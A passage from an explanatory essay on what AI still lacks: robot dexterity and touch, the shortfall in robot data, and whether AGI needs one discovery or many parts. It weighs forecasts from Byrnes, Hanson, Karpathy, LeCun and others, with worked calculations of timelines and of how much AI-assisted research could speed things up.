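With so few trials, chance has a large effect. A system that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials could have a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. Oddly, the table shows that V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at moving a box to another place than at just grasping one. V-JEPA 2's advantage over Octo is still large on most tasks, which suggests that watching video can make up for a shortage of robot data.

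The success rates depended partly on human help. For each pick-and-place task, people gave the system three pictures, showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination and the final result, so it didn't have to work out these stages itself. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well. They say that longer plans remain difficult. V-JEPA 2 is evidence that a designed planner can control an arm, but on much shorter tasks than a VLA can already do by imitation.

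### Touch and engineered structure

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, doubts that either approach will soon produce skilful robot hands. In 2018 he proposed the manual dexterity of a six-year-old as a goal for AI. A child of that age can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks, pick up a cat safely and judge whether an unfamiliar object needs one hand, two hands or a whole-body lift. He wrote that no robot could do any of these things with new objects in a new place.

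In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks responds to people who want robots to learn everything from data, and who often cite speech recognition, image recognition and LLMs. He says that in all three cases, engineers first built a way to present the data to the learner. Speech recognition systems commonly cut sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies. Image recognition networks keep neighbouring points together and look for the same patterns across the whole image. LLMs receive text already divided into common words and parts of words. Some of these methods came from technologies for sending speech, pictures and writing to other people, so engineers already knew which information had to be kept. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.

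People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets and takes four times as long, even though she can still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Figure and Tesla were planning to train robots mainly on videos of people, which don't record what the people feel through touch.

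Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. They typically train a network to go directly from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan for the task and use touch to adjust it as they go. The criticism applies only partly to π0.7, because it chooses a subtask and a picture of the result before it moves, but it has no touch sensors to help it adjust them.

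Brooks's argument about touch is stronger than his argument about engineered structure. Modern networks need less built-in structure than he suggests. V-JEPA 2, for instance, uses transformers that cut video into small blocks, without the convolution he describes. But no learner, however general, can discover from a silent video how hard somebody is squeezing a tomato. Lacking a sensor is still different from lacking a specialised module. If engineers built good artificial skin and recorded enough data from it, a general network might learn to use that data as it learned to use images. A group at MIT has begun to collect such data with a device that attaches a touch-sensitive robot hand to a person's hand.

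Supporters of larger models can reply that robots are already doing things that seem to need touch. π0.7 peels vegetables using only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. These positions give some indirect information about force. If the arm presses a peeler against a carrot and stops short of its target, the remaining distance depends on how hard it is pressing. But this is much cruder than a fingertip, and many of the best demonstrations need little force or precision. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding a towel requires only opening and closing the hand, with an accuracy of one to three centimetres.

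Holson has proposed an Olympics for humanoid robots, with 15 tasks that an eight-year-old could do. The tasks include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months after Brooks publicised this challenge, Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. This is impressive progress, but the company first gave its model extra training for them, which a child would not need.

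Forecasts differ accordingly. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying in March 2025 that this was "a few-years-away problem". It also quotes Brooks as saying that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Neither is neutral, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's own company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Brooks also advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot in case it falls, which would be difficult if the robot were doing plumbing in their home.

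### How much robot data is missing

The best-known estimate of the shortfall comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley. In August 2025, he wrote in Science Robotics that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. One can get a similar figure from Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words:

11 trillion words ÷ 250 words per minute = 44 billion minutes ≈ 84,000 years

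In 2024, Physical Intelligence trained its first model on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, or a little over a year. By this measure, the gap was almost a hundred-thousandfold. In November 2025, another company, Generalist AI, reported training a model on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, which reduces the gap to roughly three-thousandfold.

These ratios are only a rough guide, because an hour of reading and an hour of movement contain different kinds of information. Nobody knows how much robot data would be enough. A six-year-old has been awake for fewer than 30,000 hours, about a tenth of Generalist AI's total, and is far more dexterous than any robot. The child has a sense of touch, chooses what to try next, inherits useful reflexes and may also have a better learning algorithm. Robots are therefore short of data partly because too little has been collected and partly because current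 networks learn from it inefficiently.

Developers hope to close the gap by paying people to operate robots, training in simulators or using videos of people. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models can transfer skills from human videos to robots once their earlier training covers enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. Goldberg favours conventional engineering, at least at first. A robot with hand-written software for planning and control can already do useful work in a warehouse, and its owners can record what happens. On this view, developers would need designed modules to collect the data that later allows robots to work without them.

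### Piloting an unfamiliar robot

Steven Byrnes thinks the need for all this data shows that today's AI uses the wrong kind of algorithm. A person who wants to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot can try the controls, work out what they do and get much better within a few hours, without anyone organising a research project. Byrnes concludes that a truly general AI would do the same with any robot body. Engineers would still have to build the hardware, but he thinks this is a small problem because remote-controlled robots are already quite capable and cheap.

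The comparison is useful because it separates the robot's body from its software. If a human operator can do a task with a robot and an AI can't, the problem is the AI's software rather than the robot's motors. But the body limits human operators too. Holson notes that they get little information about force or touch and can usually only open and close the robot's fingers. Lighting a match through such a robot would probably be harder than with numb fingertips, so Byrnes seems too optimistic about the hardware.

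The human operator also starts with decades of experience moving a body and handling objects. Engineers have often made the task easier by letting the operator move a copy of the robot's arm, which the real arm follows. People can learn controls that do not resemble an arm, such as an excavator's levers, but becoming good at them takes much longer than a few hours. A fair comparison would therefore give the AI plenty of earlier experience with other bodies.

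π0.7 had that experience, and its T-shirt test comes close to the comparison that Byrnes has in mind. Both the model and the expert operators were attempting the task on that robot for the first time, and the model did equally well. This counts against the idea that current methods need a new project for every body. But it was only one task, which the model had learned on other robots, and first attempts do not show who would learn faster. The operators could improve during the afternoon, while the model's weights stayed the same.

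Robots can improve with a few hours of practice if engineers set up the training. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence reported a reinforcement learning method that made its models faster at precise tasks using only a few hours of data. But Byrnes's operator needs no one to set up the training. The service Physical Intelligence opened to customers in October 2026 still invites them to upload data from their own robots and train the model on it, which is a small robotics project for each customer.

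Even if Byrnes is right that a general AI would need no such projects, it might still need a specialised module for movement. A person controlling a robot uses a whole brain, including a cerebellum that learns from errors. The patients who could not adapt to prism glasses would probably also struggle to adapt to a new robot. A motor-learning system like the cerebellum could work with any body, so engineers would need to design it only once.

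## What the answer implies for the timing and pace of AI progress

Nobody knows whether designing a motor-learning system like the cerebellum would take two years or twenty. A missing part like this can affect both when human-substitutable AI arrives and how fast AI improves just before then, and people often confuse the two. AI might improve a little every year and match human workers in 2060, or it might stay well below them until 2045 and overtake them within a month. Employers and governments would have decades to adjust in the first case, because AI would do most of nearly every job long before it could do all of it, but they would have almost no time in the second.

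### One missing discovery

In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025, with an addition from July 2026), Steven Byrnes says he thinks LLMs will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whatever developers add to them. He expects a different design to do it, one based on the learning algorithm he thinks the human cortex uses. He guesses it will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050.

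He does not rule out 2030 because AI has changed quickly before. GPT-4 came only five years after the first LLMs in 2018, and as recently as 2012 few AI researchers worked on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He does not rule out 2050 either, because a simple idea can take a long time to find. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that may have a short proof, though mathematicians have failed to find one despite a $1 million prize.

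The forecast depends on how few discoveries Byrnes thinks are missing. A brain that learns from scratch could still be very complicated. In part 2 of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he points out that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 different places. He is betting that it has roughly one. He also thinks the few drives a machine needs to become intelligent may be easy to build. That leaves one hard discovery, and he expects progress after it to go roughly like this:

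1. The new kind of AI starts from scratch and cannot get a head start by imitating human writing, as LLMs do. For years it solves only toy problems, and few people pay attention.
2. Researchers do most of the work during this period. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled human player but then needed little extra work to become far better.
3. Once the AI does something impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research are enough to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in practically every field.
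4. This last stage takes two years at most, and a single training run might cover all of it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures, also describes a final stage that lasts months, but for a different reason. According to Byrnes, the final stage in that scenario takes millions of person-years of research, which AI systems do very quickly. He thinks there will be little research left to do.

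Byrnes also expects the new AI to need very little computing power, about a thousandth of what developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new design would need:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² operations

Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, could do this in 23 days at full speed. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough, though training on it could take many months. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build such an AI, and a breakthrough would spread very quickly.

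One of Byrnes's readers objected that storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. The objection holds only if a machine must store something for every synapse, which may not be true. But nobody can estimate the requirements of an unknown algorithm very well, so Byrnes's figure is much less certain than the claim that the cortex is a powerful learner.

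### Whether weaker versions would come first

Critics of this forecast mostly accept that better designs than LLMs may exist. They doubt that one could stay obscure until shortly before it overtakes people, because researchers would first have incomplete versions that worked less well but were still useful. Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck let the AI do impressive things yet kept it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one that would.

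Byrnes's own theory of the brain suggests a problem with this answer. If all mammals have much the same cortical algorithm, a rat shows what a small version of it can do. A program that learned to move around and handle objects as well as a rat does would be valuable to robotics companies. Byrnes accepts that early versions might earn money in robotics, but expects them to remain a niche product. They seem unlikely to stay niche when robotics companies are spending heavily on better learning methods and watching each other closely.

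A reply under *Foom and Doom 1* argues that the new design would probably perform better if developers also trained it to imitate the best human data, using perhaps 10²⁶ operations, or combined it with an LLM. Its first versions would then start from a higher level and improve more gradually. The original AlphaGo got such a start from human games, and Byrnes's argument is compatible with developers doing the same for the new design.

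Other readers doubted that the core is simple. Byrnes points to the small size of the genome, but it could hold twenty learning rules about as easily as one, so researchers can't infer from its size how many discoveries they still have to make.

LLMs might turn into the next design or help to discover it. Developers could change the architecture bit by bit until people started calling it something else. Byrnes disagrees and expects LLMs to help with research in roughly the way search engines and programming tools do. He adds that even if LLMs made the discovery by themselves, the sudden jump would still follow.

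History is also a reason for caution about expecting a sudden jump in AI progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of a technological jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a machine's speed had been rising by 10 km/h a year and a new model was 100 km/h faster, the jump would equal ten years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that large jumps are extremely rare in technology, and that no argument has convinced the group to expect one in AI, though it still considers the question open. Byrnes accepts that large jumps are rare but offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier.

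### Hanson's many tools

Robin Hanson, who doubted that a model of the cortex would be enough, expects progress to come from a great many improvements. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he thinks the brain has many different modules and that a single mental task may involve many of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them. If every module contributes equally and their contributions add up, doubling one module's contribution raises the total by 25% in a system of four modules, but by 1% in a system of a hundred.

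Hanson supports this with examples from outside AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that companies, schools and nations get most of their advantage from many specific tools and little from a few general ones. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and even a big invention usually needs many small ones before it works well. He sees no reason for intelligence to be different. He suggests that people who expect intelligence to have a simple essence may be thinking of mathematics and of geniuses like John von Neumann, rather than of how businesses or animals compete.

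Eliezer Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view, because it played Go better after discarding everything people knew about the game. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018) that one large advance should not much change the overall estimate of how lumpy AI progress is, just as one large earthquake is little evidence of how often large earthquakes happen. He suggested checking whether a few papers receive an unusually large share of the citations in AI research. Citations follow nearly the same pattern in most fields, so he expected AI to look normal. But he noted that this test could be flawed, because citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance.

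Language technology has examples for both sides. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which is what Hanson would expect. But around 2014, neural networks that learned to translate whole sentences began to replace complicated systems that engineers had designed piece by piece, and soon outperformed them. A general learner can therefore overtake a large collection of tools fairly quickly, at least within one field.

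Open Philanthropy's staff answered the larger argument well by suggesting that a few insights might not directly improve an AI's performance everywhere, but might let it learn very quickly how to improve. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson thinks the brain is, even if a small number of learning algorithms produced it. LLMs developed in roughly this way, since training gave them knowledge of thousands of subjects that engineers did not add separately.

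A model can read much of the content of human civilisation in a few months of training, which also weakens the idea that AI progress will be slow because AI has to accumulate that content. Gradual accumulation, as Hanson describes it, is still more likely for knowledge that people never wrote down.

Hanson's dates have held up less well. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several centuries. He trusted researchers' estimates of how far their own specialties had come in 20 years, because people who consider AI in general tend to forget the messy details. AI agents can now complete some software tasks that take a person days, which is hard to reconcile with such slow progress. His estimate could still be right for the most difficult physical jobs.

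He expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but thinks it will spread across the world and won't come from a single system, because others can copy an invention or trade with the inventor. He also thinks human evolution included something like a jump, when several modest improvements in observing, imitating and communicating took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate culture and soon left other apes far behind.

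### How quickly researchers can test an idea

The time needed to build the missing parts depends on how researchers look for them. In his exchange with Hanson on Extropy-chat, Smigrodzki argued that AI researchers could find their own solutions by changing code and seeing what worked. He estimated that this was "4 orders of magnitude" (10,000 times) faster and cheaper than studying living brains.

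The estimate compares two kinds of research, not evolution with engineering. His own figures, at least six months (about 260,000 minutes) for a mouse experiment and five minutes for a change in code, give an even larger difference in time:

260,000 ÷ 5 = 52,000

He concluded that general AI would arrive long before anyone could copy a mouse's brain into a computer, and that neuroscience had directly led to hardly any advances in AI.

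The advantage is much smaller for today's largest models. If researchers can judge an idea only after a three-month training run, they test it just twice as fast as a neuroscientist with a six-month mouse experiment. Robots also have to move in real time, and researchers can't check in five minutes whether an assistant still remembers a client after a year. Smigrodzki's argument works best for parts that researchers can test in small models, so it supports an early date for a better learning algorithm more than for reliable memory or skilful robot hands.

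### Waiting for several parts

A simple calculation shows how much the number of missing parts could matter. The figures are only an illustration. Suppose that researchers look for all the parts at the same time, that each search has the same chance of success every year whatever happens in the others, and that each part takes 10 years to find on average. The average wait for all *n* parts is then:

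10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) years

With five parts, the first is found after 2 years on average, because five searches are under way at once. The next three take another 2.5, 3.3 and 5 years in turn, and the last takes 10 more.

| Number of missing parts | Average wait for all of them | Chance of finding them all within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 63% |
| 5 | 22.8 years | 10% |
| 20 | 36 years | 0.01% |

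Finding twenty parts takes less than four times as long as finding one, because the searches run in parallel. If they ran one after another, the average wait would be 200 years. But even with parallel searches, needing many parts makes early success very unlikely. Hanson made a similar point to AI Impacts. If AI depended on one big discovery, expected in 200 years, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. If it depended on many small steps, it would take close to 200 years, perhaps 10% more or less.

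*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its forecast on a similar list of six problems: planning at several levels, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalisation and reliability. It says that the time until AGI is the time needed to solve each of them. Under the assumptions above, six parts would take 24.5 years on average. The post also says that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six, which is too strong. Agents have become reliable enough for much longer tasks, and robots have begun to combine familiar skills in new ways. This partial progress should reduce the time still needed to solve those problems.

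In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes a common conclusion from such lists, that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. He asks how much of a new paradigm it would need. His landmarks behind today's LLMs include modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The last three came within 14 years of the first, or about one every five years. At that rate, AGI could be close if it needs only one more landmark of similar size, but about 23 years away if it needs five, one after another. However, people choose landmarks with hindsight, and the search may now go faster because it has more funding. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers looking for designs that learn from far less experience. Waymo's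 self-driving system can still drive in circles for no apparent reason after more than 200 million miles, equivalent to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving.

### Why the last part can bring a jump

A long list of missing parts would make progress gradual, as Hanson expects, if each part is useful by itself. Suppose an AI needs five parts. If each adds a fifth of the value of a human worker, the last one takes the AI from 80% to 100% of that value. If the AI can't work until it has all five, the last one takes it from 0% to 100%, even if the discoveries come at the same times in both cases.

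A reader of *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* compared this to the first atomic bomb. The bomb required many small advances, none of which produced an explosion by itself. When engineers combined them, the largest yield of a nuclear device went from zero to about 22,000 tonnes of TNT.

Most real jobs are somewhere between these extremes, because people can supply what the AI lacks. An office can use an AI that forgets everything overnight if somebody briefs it each morning. The AI's usefulness then grows gradually, but the number of jobs it can take over completely may stay near zero for years, then rise steeply when its memory improves. *Is there a name for the theory that there will be fast …* quotes a version of this argument from a newsletter on AI safety. In that version, humans can learn so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as absorbing culture, and almost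 every task needs these at close to the human level. When AI reaches that level, it will seem to overtake people at many tasks at once, even if the underlying abilities improved steadily.

The size of the jump therefore depends on which part comes last. Nearly every job requires people to remember what happened last month, so if long-term memory arrived last, AI might quickly become able to replace people in most occupations. If a good sense of touch arrived last, office workers would already have felt the effects, and the final change would mainly concern plumbers, nurses and others who work with their hands. Even then, somebody would have to build millions of robots, which is much slower than copying software.

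### AI that works on AI

Developers hope that AI will help them find whatever is missing sooner. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

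These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. They also measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64% as long as before:

0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.64

Waiting for experiments, choosing between ideas and discussing results would soon take up most of the time.

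For AI research to speed up without limit, each improvement has to lead to another at least as large. If each improvement led to another only 60% as large, the total gain would level off at 2.5 times the first improvement. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. Current AI can speed up research considerably without causing runaway progress, though this could change as models improve.

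AI will probably help more with some missing parts than with others. It should help with building a better memory system, because researchers can describe what the system should do and agents can try many versions against a test. It is less likely to help find the algorithm that Byrnes has in mind, because nobody knows what a promising first version would look like and agents are still weak at deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. Better touch requires sensors and physical experiments, which agents can plan but not run any faster.

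In the earlier illustration, if AI doubled the rate of success in all five searches after ten years, the average wait would fall from 22.8 years to 16.3. With only one part missing, the same help would cut the wait from 10 years to 8.2. AI research assistants therefore matter most if Hanson is right about the number of parts. But they would have to help with every part, because if one of the five searches got no help, the wait would still average at least 10 years, however quickly AI found the other four parts.

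In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel infers from the laboratories' spending that they expect their models to remain bad at learning on the job. He observes that they train models in one professional skill after another, such as making PowerPoint slides. A company about to automate its best AI researchers would not need to do this, because researchers that good could build a model that picked up such skills on the job. One could answer that it is cheaper to teach a skill once during training than separately in every office, and Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers. The spending is therefore only weak evidence of what the laboratories expect. A company that expected a breakthrough in two years would also still want something to sell in the meantime.

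### What the forecasts are about

Published forecasts often seem to disagree more than they do, because they refer to different things. The AI Futures group revised its estimates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave his forecast in an interview with Patel. The magazine Alliancy reported LeCun's latest view in September 2026. The table compares these forecasts with Byrnes's.

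| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | Length of task that AI agents can complete | Doubles every 4 to 4.5 months | Measured trend |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | If it arrives before 2100, a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters | Combined judgement of many people |
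| Karpathy | AGI, including agents that could work like an employee | About a decade | Missing abilities |
| LeCun | Human-level intelligence | LLMs are "not a viable path" | Missing architecture |
| Byrnes | Superintelligence based on the brain's learning algorithm | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 | One missing algorithm |

Forecasting from a trend doesn't require a theory of how the mind works. If agents could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours in March 2026, that length would have to double seven times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, agents would get there in 28 months, in July 2028. At seven months per doubling, roughly the average since 2019, they would get there in April 2030. Anthropic uses the same reasoning when it says that in 2027 AI may be able to do tasks that take people weeks, if the trend continues.

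The trend includes improvements such as reasoning models and better harnesses, so it already accounts for a steady supply of new parts. This makes it more robust than a forecast that assumes only larger models. But it comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can score. An agent that could complete a year's worth of programming might still forget its colleagues' preferences and be unable to handle physical tools. The trend could also slow if year-long tasks depend on some ability that shorter ones hardly use, and a curve fitted to shorter tasks would not show this in advance.

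The panel's dates may look cautious because its definition of AGI is demanding. A system that failed in a single desk occupation would not qualify. The dates also apply only if such AI arrives this century. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. This and the conditional median of 2050 imply a chance of very roughly 40% by 2050. The panelists did not have to agree about modules, so the result can't show which view is right. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

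Karpathy's forecast depends more directly on missing parts. He told Patel that today's agents can't replace an employee because they lack several things, including continual learning and reliable computer use, and that fixing these problems would take about ten years. He also compared the transformer to a piece of cortex and wondered what in AI corresponds to the hippocampus or the amygdala. He is thus close to the view that AI needs a general learner with several additions, and his date is mainly an experienced engineer's estimate of how long those additions will take.

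LeCun's claim is about how to reach human-level AI and does not imply a late date. If the missing pieces are a world model and a planner, a laboratory that already has simple versions of both might be quite close. Believing in one general learner does not imply an early date either. Byrnes, for example, thinks less is missing than Karpathy does, but gives a range that extends to 2050 because nobody can predict how long a new idea will take to find.
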